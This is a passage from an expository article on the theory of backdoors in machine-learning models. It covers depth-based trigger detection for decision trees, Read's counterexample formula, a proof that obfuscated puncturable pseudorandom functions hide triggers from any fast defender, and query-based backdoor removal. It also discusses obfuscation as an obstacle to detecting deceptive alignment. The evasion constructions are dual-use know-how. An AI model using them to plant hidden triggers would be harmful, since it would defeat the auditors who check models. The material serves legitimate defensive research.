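Decision trees are a less contrived class. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit is tested next. The path ends at a leaf, which gives the tree's output, 0 or 1. The size of a tree is its number of leaves. In this part of the work, D is always uniform, so each bit of a random input is an independent fair coin toss.

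The defender follows the path that x' takes through the suspect tree, counts the different bits that the tree asks about on the way, and rejects if there are too many. That count is the depth of the leaf. A repeated question doesn't add to it, because the path has already settled the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that this simple check works:

1. An input reaches a leaf of depth k only if k particular bits have the right values. A fraction 2^-k of all inputs reach it.
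2. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf of depth k in the original tree and a leaf of depth k* in the backdoored tree. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit along both paths reaches the same two leaves. The paths involve at most k + k* bits, so at least a fraction 2^-(k + k*) of inputs do this.
3. The two trees disagree on the trigger, so they disagree on all of those inputs too. A valid backdoor allows disagreement on at most a fraction ε. Therefore k + k* must be at least log2(1/ε).
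4. Random inputs seldom reach deep leaves. In a tree with s leaves, at most s of them have depth t or more, and each receives at most a fraction 2^-t of inputs. The chance of reaching any of them is at most s/2^t.

The attacker had to choose the original tree first, so the trigger is a random input to that tree. So k is probably small, and k* must be large to make up the sum.

Suppose the trees have up to 1,000 leaves, the backdoor has ε = 2^-40, and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. On heads, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. On tails, the trigger's depths in the original and backdoored trees add up to at least 40, so the defender misses it only if its depth is 19 or less in the backdoored tree and therefore at least 21 in the original. The chance of that is at most 1,000/2^21, or about 0.05%. The defender therefore wins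 more than 99.9% of rounds.

Suppose Eve wants to pass one taxpayer's filing, which reaches a leaf of depth 10 in her tree. She could add a chain of thirty questions about new bits below that leaf. Any answer that doesn't match the taxpayer's filing leads to the old verdict, and thirty matches lead to the new one. This adds only thirty leaves and changes one verdict in 2^40, but it puts the filing at depth 40, where the check catches it. By the third step of the proof, no cleverer tree could put the filing at a depth of less than 30.

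The general rule is to reject when 2^-depth is at most δ/s, and the guarantee holds for any ε below δ²/s². Since the trees in the theorem have polynomially many leaves, this satisfies the definition of efficient defendability, but only for uniform inputs.

The depth check needs no samples and takes about as much computation as running the tree once, far less than learning requires. The VC dimension of trees with 1,000 leaves is at least 1,000, because one can pick an input from each leaf and label these inputs in any way. For a guarantee of 99.9%, the voting defense would need more than a thousand samples, each containing at least about three million inputs.

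Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a fast algorithm can learn polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples. Fast algorithms do exist if the learner can choose its inputs. A defender who has the tree can compute its output on any input, so a defense based on learning would also run in polynomial time. Trees are therefore an example of defense being faster than learning, and the evidence that defense can be possible where fast learning is not comes from the random functions.

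The proof relies on the bits being independent. Suppose the second bit equals the first on all but one input in a trillion. One tree tests only the first bit and another tests only the second. They disagree on a trillionth of inputs, but their leaves all have depth 1, which violates the inequality in the third step. This pair alone would not win the game for the attacker, since a random trigger almost never falls where the two bits differ. Dependence between bits can also make deep leaves common. If forty bits are always equal, half of all inputs may follow a path that tests all forty, and rejecting every input that reaches depth 20 or more would constantly raise false alarms. The entries in a real tax filing depend on one another in many such ways. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant on each of several regions,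 perhaps even when D is not uniform.

### Mechanistic defenses and Read's formula

Christiano and colleagues call a defense mechanistic if it uses the way the function computes its answer on the given input. Their main example is the depth check, which runs the suspect tree only on x' and relies on the path that led to the answer. The vote is not mechanistic because it only compares answers.

Experimental researchers work on a related problem, mechanistic anomaly detection, in which they try to flag outputs that a model produced through abnormal internal processing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes attempts at this problem as rare and uses backdoors as a test case. Its method tries to attribute the model's outputs to trusted data instead of analyzing the model's internal activations. The depth check doesn't need trusted data, but it works on a tree,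 whose structure is easy to interpret.

Thomas Read found a formula for which one extension of the check to Boolean formulas fails. Boolean formulas combine input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, and a gate with two inputs can receive four patterns: 00, 01, 10 and 11. In this extension, the defender runs the formula on x', notes which pattern each gate receives, and rejects x' if some gate receives a pattern that it would rarely get from a random input.

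The original function in his example is x_n AND x_(n−1), which is 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula works through the bits in order and carries a value v along. It starts with v = x_1, and for each k from 2 to n − 1 it replaces v with

(v OR (x_n AND x_k)) AND x_k.

The last value of v is the answer. If x_n is 1, the new v equals x_k whatever the old v was, so the formula outputs x_(n−1), just like the original. If x_n is 0, the new v is the old v AND x_k, so the answer is 1 only if x_1 to x_(n−1) are all 1, while the original function gives 0. The two functions therefore disagree on exactly one input, the string of n − 1 ones followed by a zero.

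With n = 41, a random input has about a 1 in 2.2 trillion chance of being the trigger, but the trigger doesn't produce an unusual input at any single gate. In each round it sends 01 to the first AND gate, 10 to the OR gate and 11 to the last AND gate. These patterns are common because for half of all inputs the switch is on and v is a copy of the latest bit. Every gate in the formula receives each of its four patterns on at least one in eight random inputs.

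Read's example therefore rules out any defense that judges each gate separately by how common its pattern is. A defense that looks at several gates together might still work. On the trigger, the switch is off and v is still 1 at the end, which is a very rare combination. But the defender can't reject every rare combination, because the full set of values in a large formula is rare on almost any input. A decision tree avoids this problem because the path to a leaf contains the conditions that matter for the answer.

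Rewriting the formula can bring the rare event into view. By the ordinary rules of logic, Read's formula is equivalent to

(x_1 AND x_2 AND … AND x_(n−1)) OR (x_n AND x_(n−1)).

The first bracket is 1 on the trigger, but with n = 41 it is 1 on a random input with probability only 2^-40, so a check for rare values inside the rewritten formula would catch the trigger. Christiano and colleagues take this as a hint that a defense for formulas might begin by rewriting them. They don't propose a procedure, and the obvious one, multiplying out every bracket, is far too slow. For example, forty brackets of the form (a OR b) joined by ANDs make a short formula, but multiplying it out produces 2^40 terms. A practical defense would have to find a useful rewriting without trying every possible one.

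### The missing natural example

Nobody has yet found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The random functions are contrived and need an enormous table, and decision trees may turn out to be efficiently learnable under the uniform distribution. Christiano and colleagues call finding such a class a central challenge for follow-up research, and they suggest circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth as a candidate. Logarithmic depth means that the longest chain of gates from input to output grows only like log n. These circuits compute the same functions as formulas of polynomial size, so Read's formula is an obstacle here too.

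Probably no fast algorithm can learn this class. In 1994, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant connected the question to discrete cube roots. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, and let y be the remainder of x³ after division by N. Cryptographers believe that recovering x from y and N is infeasible without the primes, but anyone can produce examples by choosing x first and computing y from it. If the input is suitably encoded, a shallow circuit built using the primes can compute the bits of x. A fast algorithm that learned such circuits from examples could therefore compute cube roots without the primes.

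The defender, by contrast, has the circuit, including its secret, but no one knows whether that is enough to recognize a trigger. If cube roots are hard to compute, a fast defense for these circuits would give the separation researchers are looking for. A proof that no such defense exists would show that attackers can hide triggers even in quite shallow circuits.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has put the general question on the research agenda of its Alignment Project, a funding program launched in July 2025. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, AISI calls the existence of such a class a central theoretical challenge for backdoor defense and asks researchers to identify one. The first round included 60 awards, and total funding reached £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The three projects described in detail in that announcement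 are on other subjects. The program is now closed to applications, and AISI says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely in 2026.

As of October 2026, no answer appears to have been published. In the MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML*, Alam and Saalmann (2026) describe a similar gap for removal, where it is still unknown what mathematical structure a defense needs. The closest new result is from Kaneko, who links learnability to reconstructing the trigger rule. If an attacker can install a trigger rule by running a public training procedure on a limited number of examples, a defender with at least as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. Kaneko limits the result to reconstruction, so it does not settle the question of runtime detection.

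## How obfuscation defeats fast defenders

Christiano and colleagues study runtime detection for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, with no limit on their depth. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and circuits of this size can carry out any computation that a polynomial-time program can. They show that, under two cryptographic assumptions, this class is not efficiently defendable, because an attacker can limit every polynomial-time defender to a success rate barely above 1/2, even though the defender reads the whole circuit.

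The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs nobody can predict, and changes its output on one input. The attacker then scrambles the code with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to hide the change.

### Puncturing a key

A pseudorandom function's outputs are unpredictable only to people who lack the key. The defender reads the full circuit, and a circuit that computes such a function normally contains the key. With the key, the defender could compute the correct output for any input and would immediately notice a changed output.

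The attacker therefore uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. Anyone who has the key K can "puncture" it at an input x*, producing a new key that computes the function correctly on every other input. A fast algorithm that has only the punctured key cannot tell the function's original output on x* from a fair coin toss.

Such functions exist if one-way functions do. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a suitable construction in 1986. It uses a pseudorandom generator that stretches an n-bit seed into 2n bits, which are split into a left seed and a right seed. The function starts with the key as its seed. For each input bit, it applies the generator to the current seed and keeps the left half if the bit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. After n steps, it outputs one bit of the final seed. The possible seeds form a binary tree with one leaf for every input.

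To puncture the key at the input 101, we discard the seeds on the path to that leaf and keep the seeds that branch off the path, which are those for 0, 11 and 100. The seed for 0 leads to the four inputs that begin with 0, the seed for 11 to two inputs, and the seed for 100 to one, so together they cover seven of the eight inputs. The eighth answer stays hidden because no fast algorithm can work out one half of the generator's output from the other half. With n = 100, the punctured key consists of 100 seeds of 100 bits each, so it takes up 10,000 bits, while the original key takes up 100. Dan Boneh and Brent Waters, along with two other groups, pointed out in 2013 and 2014 that one-way functions are enough for puncturing.

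### What an obfuscator guarantees

An obfuscator turns a circuit into another circuit with the same behavior. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same answer on every input, no fast algorithm can tell their obfuscated forms apart. For example, "a AND b" and "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)" compute the same function. If both are padded to the same size, nobody with a realistic computer could tell from the obfuscated circuit which version the programmer had written. The survey *Indistinguishability obfuscation* describes the goal as "pseudocanonicalization", meaning that all programs for the same function are given a form that looks the same to fast algorithms.

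The iO guarantee does not ensure that any particular secret in the code stays hidden, and it does not apply to two circuits that differ on even one input. Boaz Barak and colleagues proposed iO in 2001 after proving that a stronger guarantee, that obfuscated code reveals no more than black-box access would, is impossible for general circuits.

A backdoored function differs from the original on at least one input, so indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) alone cannot hide a backdoor. The proof also needs puncturing to cover that input.

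### The proof in three comparisons

The attacker makes all 2^n inputs equally likely, draws a key K at random, and sets f to be the obfuscated circuit for the pseudorandom function with key K. After seeing the trigger x*, the attacker writes a program that contains the punctured key, x* and one stored bit, which is the opposite of f(x*). The program outputs the stored bit on x* and uses the punctured key on every other input. Obfuscating this program gives the backdoored function f*. Since the iO guarantee covers only circuits of equal size, the attacker also pads the simpler circuit for f with idle gates before obfuscating it.

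The two functions disagree only on x*, so the backdoor is valid with ε = 2^-n, the smallest value possible for any backdoor when inputs are uniform.

The proof introduces a third function, g, which the defender never sees. Its program is the same as the one for f*, except that the stored bit is the original answer. So g has the punctured key inside it but behaves exactly like f. Christiano and colleagues then move from what the defender sees on heads to what it sees on tails:

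1. **From (f, x) to (f, x*).** Both x and x* are random inputs that have nothing to do with f, so the two pairs have exactly the same distribution. This step needs no assumption.
2. **From (f, x*) to (g, x*).** The circuits behave identically, so iO makes their obfuscated forms indistinguishable. The defender also knows x*, which appears in only one of the programs, but the formal definition of iO covers a defender with this kind of side information.
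3. **From (g, x*) to (f*, x*).** The programs differ only in the stored bit, and puncturing makes the original answer look like a coin toss. Suppose a fast defender could tell g from f*. Then anyone with the punctured key and a candidate for the missing answer could write the program around that candidate, obfuscate it, and let the defender reveal whether the candidate was right. That would break the puncturable function.

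A fast defender can't notice any of the three changes, so it can't notice all of them together. Let a be a fast algorithm's largest possible edge against the obfuscator, and b its largest possible edge in telling the punctured answer from a random bit. The third comparison contributes up to 2b, because a random bit matches the original answer half the time. The defender therefore wins with probability at most 1/2 + a/2 + b. If a and b are both 2^-40, the defender's gain over guessing is at most about 1.4 in a trillion.

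These probabilities are averages over the random key, so, as with the shattered set, the attacker can pick an f that does at least as well as the average.

A defender can hold x* and still not notice the one answer that changed, since it doesn't know what that answer used to be. It can't work out the old answer from the other answers, which look like unrelated coin tosses, or from the code, because f* contains only the punctured key. The samples that the game provides add nothing, since the defender could draw random inputs and run the circuit on them itself.

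The special-cased random functions from the previous section are also unpredictable functions with one exception, but there the defender wins by reading the exception in the function's description. Obfuscation prevents the defender from doing this, so whether a class is defendable depends on how its functions are written down as well as on what they compute.

### An unlimited defender would win

This result is consistent with the earlier theorem about defenders with unlimited computing time. If every circuit in a class has a description of R bits, the class contains at most 2^R functions, so its VC dimension is at most R. For n = 100 and circuits with descriptions of a trillion bits, ε is 2^-100, so the voting defense would fail in at most about 1.2 × 10^-17 of rounds.

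If no two keys give nearly identical functions, a defender with unlimited computing power could search for the key. It would test each of the 2^100 keys by comparing that key's function with the suspect circuit on a few hundred random inputs, then use the matching key to compute the original answer on x'. The circuit contains all the information needed to identify the trigger, but no real computer could try that many keys.

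Because the barrier is purely computational, the theorem has to rest on some unproven assumption. If every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly (P = NP), a fast algorithm could find a small circuit to fit any set of labeled examples. Polynomial-size circuits would then be efficiently learnable and therefore efficiently defendable. A proof of the impossibility result without assumptions would thus also prove that P and NP differ, which is still an open problem.

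The theorem needs a fast obfuscator even though the attacker in the game has unlimited time. A slow obfuscator exists without any assumption. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes one that goes through all circuits of a given size in a fixed order and outputs the first that computes the right function, so equivalent circuits of equal size produce identical outputs. But in the third comparison, the person testing a candidate answer has to run the obfuscator. If that takes exponential time, the test no longer contradicts the security of the punctured key. A slow obfuscator could also give the backdoor away. One that always output the smallest equivalent circuit would probably output a larger circuit for f* than for f, because recording the exception takes extra gates.

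### What the attack depends on

To evade the voting defense, an attacker needs an original function that no fast algorithm can learn, as well as unreadable code. Suppose Eve's model is a simple cutoff rule with one randomly chosen taxpayer's verdict reversed, and she obfuscates it perfectly. The voting defense never looks at the code, so it detects the reversal as easily as it would without obfuscation.

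In the proof, this function is a keyed coin toss, which would be useless to a tax authority on its own, but a useful model could include one. Suppose Eve's model applies sensible rules to most filings and uses a pseudorandom function to decide the borderline tenth. She could then reverse the verdict on a random borderline filing, and the same three comparisons would apply. In the full game, this limits any fast defender to a success rate of about 95%, since the defender can do no better than guess on the borderline filings.

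The attacker also writes both the original function and the backdoored one directly. The original is already obfuscated, so the defender can't reject every program that looks obfuscated. A real buyer could refuse all obfuscated models, although vendors have an innocent reason to obfuscate their code, which is to protect trade secrets. An attacker who can only corrupt training data cannot use this method, because ordinary training does not output a program the attacker designed.

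The class must also be rich enough to contain obfuscated programs, so the theorem does not cover cutoff rules or decision trees, and it leaves the question about shallow circuits open. But large neural networks are rich enough in principle. The Alignment Research Center notes that Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. Translating a circuit into a network is simple because, for inputs of 0 or 1, a standard network unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) is an AND gate, and one that computes 1 − a is a NOT gate. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, a related 2024 paper by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, applies obfuscation to neural networks.

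The theorem is a worst-case statement. It shows that no fast method succeeds against every attacker, but it does not estimate how many real models could contain a trigger this well hidden. A method might fail against this construction and still catch every backdoor that anyone has planted so far.

### How solid the assumptions are

Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, so few researchers would dispute that assumption. Confidence in iO is more recent. The first candidate constructions, from 2013 onward, relied on new assumptions that researchers had invented for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of these. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction from assumptions with a long history of study, and published it at a leading theory conference in 2021. They assume that four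 problems are hard even for algorithms whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial:

- Learning with errors (LWE): telling random linear equations with a small error in each from pure noise.
- Learning parity with noise, over large fields: the same task when only a few equations contain errors, but those errors can be large.
- Predicting a certain very simple kind of pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.
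- A problem in groups with a special "bilinear" structure: telling g^(xy) from a random element, given g^x and g^y.

A large quantum computer could solve the last of these. Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026), in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, report that nobody has yet used well-founded assumptions to build iO that resists quantum attacks, or shown that doing so is impossible. The theorem of Christiano and colleagues is therefore well supported for defenders with ordinary computers, but it might not hold for a defender with a quantum computer.

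Many researchers have tried to close this gap with lattice problems such as LWE, which quantum computers are not known to solve, but these attempts have a poor record. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalysis of the Subspace Flooding Assumption for Post-Quantum iO*, broke one of the assumptions behind them. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) found that every earlier attempt in one family of proposals either lacked a proof from a self-contained assumption or relied on a new assumption that others later attacked. Hsieh, Jain and Lin have since proposed another candidate in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*.

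*Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) shows that, assuming only LWE, a method for obfuscating pseudorandom functions is enough to obfuscate every program. The backdoor attack obfuscates only pseudorandom functions and slightly altered versions of them, but this result suggests that doing so may be no easier than general obfuscation.

### What obfuscation costs

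iO is still impractical. In *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (2014), Apon, Huang and colleagues used an early candidate construction to obfuscate a function with 16-bit inputs, which took about seven hours on a 32-core machine. The obfuscated program filled 31 gigabytes and took about three hours to run once. A complete table of the function's answers would fit in 8 kilobytes, and publishing it would be a perfect obfuscation, because equivalent programs have the same table. iO is therefore useful only when inputs are too long to tabulate. PSE, a cryptography group at the Ethereum Foundation, set a roadmap target of 64-bit inputs for the third quarter of 2026 and described this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale".

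In *Diamond iO* (2025, last revised June 2026), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park estimate that they have made one slow step at least 2^118 times faster. That step now takes less than 10^-31 percent of the time needed to run the obfuscated program. Even if the step took only one machine operation, running the program once would take more than 10^33 operations, or about 30 million years at a billion billion operations per second. They call iO "far from practical". Their scheme also needs new assumptions, including a version of evasive LWE, and *Evasive LWE* (2025) presents attacks on several versions of that assumption.

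In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) faced almost the same engineering problem as the backdoor attacker. The security of their signature scheme depends on obfuscating programs that contain a puncturable pseudorandom function, but they judged the overhead of the best available obfuscation method too large and implemented the scheme without obfuscation.

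The Alignment Research Center remarks that an attacker might be able to use a *private* puncturable pseudorandom function instead of iO. With such a function, the punctured key also hides the location of the puncture. Given two inputs and a key punctured at one of them, no fast algorithm can determine which input it was punctured at.

The Center does not give a proof, but a rough argument goes as follows. The attacker punctures the key at a random input to get f and at x* to get f*. Each function can be wrong only at its own punctured input, so the two disagree on at most two inputs. Because of privacy, the defender cannot tell whether x' is the punctured input. About half the time, the answer at x* stays the same and the attacker forfeits on tails. Even so, no fast defender could win much more than 75% of rounds, and efficient defendability requires a success rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

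Cryptographers can build private puncturable functions from the learning with errors (LWE) assumption. If the argument can be fully proved, the impossibility result would no longer depend on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and it would probably extend to defenders with quantum computers. The attack would also require far less computation.

### Whether trained networks are obfuscated

The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated puncturable function. But it considers it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, since people still understand little of what goes on inside most networks. It therefore treats obfuscation as a potential problem for detecting deceptive alignment in practice.

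A network is obfuscated in the informal sense if researchers can't yet read it. The sense in the theorem is much stronger. Under iO, no fast algorithm, including ones that nobody has invented, can tell apart two programs with the same behavior. Training offers no such guarantee. Two networks that compute the same function can have very different weights, and a simple statistical test may tell them apart. Anthropic's linear probes succeeded on deliberately backdoored language models, which is evidence that those models at least were not obfuscated in the strong sense, even though nobody could have found the backdoor by reading the weights.

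Trained networks also differ from the theorem's example in what they compute. The example computes a pseudorandom function, which no one could learn from any amount of data, but training can largely recover what a network learned from data. Trained networks resemble the example more closely on borderline inputs, where two training runs on the same data may well give different answers. If a trigger lies among those inputs, a disagreement between the suspect model and a retrained one is weak evidence of a backdoor.

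None of this is a fast defense for trained networks, and nobody has proved that one exists. The theorem rules out any method that works for all polynomial-size circuits using only the code and the input. A successful method must use something particular to trained networks or something the attacker in the game kept secret. The unpunctured key K would be enough, because a defender who had it could compute the original answer on x' and compare it with the circuit's output. A training record might reveal something equally useful about a real model.

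## Removing a backdoor without finding it

The removal procedures that Goldwasser and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025 at STOC, a leading theory conference, use only the model's answers to queries, so even perfect obfuscation of its code makes no difference. The defender asks questions whose answers the attacker has probably left unchanged, then uses those answers to work out a clean one. The defender must know something about the model's task to do this.

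### Right answers from a faulty program

The idea goes back to the 1980s, when theorists looked for ways to get right answers out of programs with bugs. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with a program P that should add and subtract numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Let n be 1,000, so that P keeps only the last three digits of a sum. A user who wants 370 + 850 and asks P directly has a 15% chance of a wrong answer, and asking again doesn't help, because P repeats itself. The user can instead pick a random number u, ask for 370 + u and 850 − u, and ask P to add the two results. With u = 640, the three steps are

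370 + 640 = 10, 850 − 640 = 210, 10 + 210 = 220.

The answer is right because u cancels out.

All three steps succeed with probability about 0.85³, or 61%. That is worse than querying P directly, but every new u gives a fresh set of queries, so the user can repeat the process and take the majority answer without ever learning which inputs P gets wrong. The majority of 101 runs is wrong only about 1% of the time, and more runs reduce this quickly.

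In this example the errors fall at random, but an attacker would choose where to put them. An attacker could corrupt just the thousand additions that begin with 370, which are 0.05% of P's two million possible inputs. The question "370 + u" would then always get a wrong answer, because only u is random. A defense against backdoors therefore needs questions that are each, taken alone, a random draw from the ordinary inputs. If the attacker has changed one answer in a thousand, each question then has a one in a thousand chance of hitting a changed answer, whatever input the defender cares about. The questions must also be related to one another, because the defender would learn nothing about that input from unrelated random questions.

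### What counts as clean

Goldwasser and colleagues need a definition of success that doesn't mention finding anything. Write D for the distribution of inputs together with their true labels. A removal procedure is secure for a family of such distributions if, for each D in the family, there is a fixed distribution of clean models such that two conditions hold for every suspect model with an error rate of at most ε₀:

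1. The procedure's output has almost the same distribution as a random draw from the clean models.
2. The output has an error rate of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

The clean distribution may depend on D but not on the suspect model. For example, the defender could choose the distribution of models that an honest training run would produce. Goldwasser and colleagues call this canonicalization because the procedure replaces the attacker's choice with a standard one.

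The strictest version of the definition measures "almost the same" by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the distance is one in a billion, the probability that the final model passes the filing of a given taxpayer on Eve's secret list is at most one in a billion higher than it would be with a clean model. The final model may still get this taxpayer wrong, as a clean one might, but Eve has practically no influence on whether it does. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this reasoning to differential privacy, where people can feel safe sharing their data because the published result would be nearly the same without it.

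The guarantee has two preconditions, and the defender can check only the first. First, the suspect model must be accurate. Testing it on about 26,500 labeled random inputs gives the error rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. Second, the true labels must lie close to a function of some known, simple kind. This is the only security assumption, and the defender assumes nothing about the suspect model beyond its measured accuracy. The true labels come from nature, and if Eve could influence them as well as the model, the guarantee would no longer hold.

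Removing a backdoor is only worthwhile if it takes fewer labeled examples or less computation than training a new model. This is possible because the defender can query the suspect model on any input they choose, while labeled examples are drawn at random.

### Cleaning a whole model

For functions of bits, Goldwasser and colleagues use Fourier analysis to remove every backdoor at once. Each input bit and each answer is 1 or −1, and all inputs are equally likely. For a set S of bit positions, χ_S(x) is the product of the bits of x in those positions. It is 1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. The Fourier coefficient of a function f on S is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. For instance, if f and χ_S agree on 75% of inputs, the coefficient is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The function f equals the sum of all the χ_S, each multiplied by its coefficient.

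Take the majority vote of three bits, which is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

For the input (1, 1, −1), the first three terms add up to ½ and the last adds another ½, so the result is 1, as it should be. Four of the function's coefficients have size ½ and the rest are 0, even if the input has many more bits that the vote ignores.

Suppose an attacker changes the answer on 1% of inputs. Each change turns a 1 into a −1 or the reverse, so it alters the product f(x)χ_S(x) by 2. The average of this product over all inputs therefore moves by at most 1% of 2, or 0.02. The four large coefficients still have size at least 0.48, and the others have size at most 0.02. A defender who lists every set with a coefficient larger than 0.25 in size gets the same four sets whichever inputs the attacker changed.

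The defender takes only this list from the suspect model and estimates the coefficients by averaging y·χ_S(x) over clean examples x with true label y. With 335 examples, all four averages are within 0.2 of the truth with 99% confidence. Their weighted sum is then within 0.8 of the right answer on every input, so its sign is always right, even on the attacker's triggers. The attacker cannot influence the result because it depends only on the clean examples and on a list that is the same for every backdoor of this size.

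Finding the list is the hard step. With 40 input bits, there are about 1.1 trillion sets of positions. A method by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, which Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour developed for Fourier coefficients, avoids checking each set individually. It splits the sets into those that contain the first bit and those that don't, and estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group. A group whose sum is below 1/16 can't contain a coefficient of size 1/4 or more, so the method drops it. It then splits the remaining groups by the second bit, and so on. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 16 groups remain after each round. Apart from estimation errors, the method examines at most 32 groups in each of 40 rounds.

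The method estimates a group's sum by comparing the model's answers on pairs of inputs that match in every bit the method hasn't yet used for splitting. A defender who can query the model can construct such pairs. Two random labeled examples seldom match this way, so the suspect model is useful even though the defender doesn't trust it.

This advantage hardly matters for the vote of three bits out of 40, because there are only 9,880 ways to choose three bits and a learner could try them all on a sample. The advantage is large for functions that depend on about log n of the n bits. With 1,024 bits, of which ten matter, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible choices. The known way to learn such functions takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, and theorists conjecture that no algorithm can learn them from random examples in polynomial time, which is all that removal takes.

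The general theorem applies only to very accurate models. It covers functions whose nonzero coefficients all have size at least τ. It requires the suspect model to err on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs, and the true labels to be equally close to a function of this kind. For the vote of three bits, the limit is about 0.17%. (The direct count above allows 1%. The theorem's limit is stricter because the published proof measures squared errors, which lowers the limit for functions with only two possible answers.) For functions of ten bits out of 1,024, τ is about 0.002, and the model may err on only one input in about 38 million. Eve's tax model is wrong on one filing in ten, which is far too often for the theorem to apply.

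When answers can be any real number, this technique appears to need a limit of order τ² on the squared error an attacker may introduce. An attacker allowed a squared error of τ² can delete a coefficient of size τ. Two suspect models with different coefficients missing would then produce different lists, so the defender's output would depend on which coefficients the attacker deleted.

### One clean answer at a time

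Goldwasser and colleagues also consider models that predict a number, such as the tax owed, from n real-valued quantities. They assume inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region inside a ball of radius 1 and the true labels lie close to a linear function. Here the defender computes a clean answer for one input x*, which the attacker may have chosen, instead of producing a whole clean model.

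The method of the adding program suggests picking a random input u and adding the model's answers on u and x* − u. This fails because x* − u is not a random draw from the region. It may fall in a part that the attacker has corrupted, or outside the region altogether. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through x*:

1. Draw a random input x and follow the straight line from x* through x to the edge of the region.
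2. Draw a second point x' on that line, by a rule that makes x' alone just as random as x.
3. Query the model at x and x', and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*.
4. Repeat with new points, and take the median of the results.

The correct rule in step 2 makes a distance r from x* likely in proportion to r^(n−1), which matches how the volume is spread. An easy mistake is to choose x' uniformly along the line. If the region is a ball in 100 dimensions centered at x*, half of the uniform choices would fall within half the radius. That inner ball makes up only 2^-100 of the volume, so an attacker could corrupt all of it without any measurable loss of accuracy and spoil half of the queries. Under the correct rule, half of the points lie in the outermost 0.7% of the line.

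As a result, both points are usually far from x* and close to each other, so extending a line through them to x* magnifies any error. Suppose the true function along one line is 3 + 2r, which equals 3 at x*. The defender queries the model at distances 0.985 and 0.995, where the true values are 4.97 and 4.99. If the model outputs 4.9705 and 4.9895, each off by 0.0005, the line through these outputs gives 3.099 at x*, an error about 200 times as large.

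In general, the error grows in proportion to the dimension n. To get within δ of the clean answer, the defender needs a model that is within δ/(20n) of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs. If n = 100 and δ = 1, the model must be within 0.0005 of the true labels, so the true labels must be that close to a linear function on 99% of inputs.

On the remaining 1% the model may answer anything, so the defender takes the median to guard against these answers. The defender discards pairs whose points are so close together that the error would grow too much, which leaves at least an eighth of the pairs. At most 32% of those involve a badly wrong answer, so most results are good and the median lies among them. With 3,200 pairs, the chance that the error exceeds the tolerance is below 0.02% for every input x*. This takes at most 6,400 queries in any number of dimensions, and no labeled examples.

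Fitting a linear function in 100 dimensions from scratch takes at least about 100 labeled examples, so removal saves little here unless labels are very expensive. The result matters mainly because the guarantee holds at inputs the attacker chose.

### Influence within the tolerance

The attacker can still decide where the answer falls within the tolerance. If the tolerance is 1, the attacker could lower a favored customer's result by nearly 1 every time. The defender can weaken this influence by adding a random offset to the answer and rounding down to a multiple of, say, 20. A shift of less than 1 then changes the rounded result with probability at most 5%, but the answer may be off by as much as 21.

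Goldwasser and colleagues offer a second remedy, which requires labeled examples and assumes that the label noise is symmetric and not malicious. They show that the attacker can bias the result only through systematic errors in the model's answers along the line. The defender can estimate these errors by comparing the model's answers with the true labels, then subtract the estimate from the result. The estimate must come from a different pair of points than the result it corrects, because the difference between two related errors can be lopsided even when both have the same distribution. The corrected result is then distributed symmetrically around the true value.

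The final step is to average these corrected results without letting a few wild ones dominate. The usual technique, the median of means, averages the results in batches and takes the median of those averages. It fails if a third of the results are wild, because even in batches of two, 56% of the batches contain at least one wild result. Goldwasser and colleagues instead take the median of each batch and then average the medians. On average, the answer then equals the true function's value, so the attacker can make it more variable but can't push it in a chosen direction.

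They also show that once n is large enough, the error grows more slowly than before, from δ/n to δ/n^(1/10). With the sample size they chose, this requires more than about 10^52 dimensions. For more realistic sizes, the constants in the proof give 99% confidence of being within δ after about 48 million labeled examples. A defender with that many examples could fit a linear function directly unless the input had millions of dimensions. The method may do much better in practice, since the constants come from a proof rather than measurements, but the theorem is mainly of theoretical interest.

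### From lines to curves

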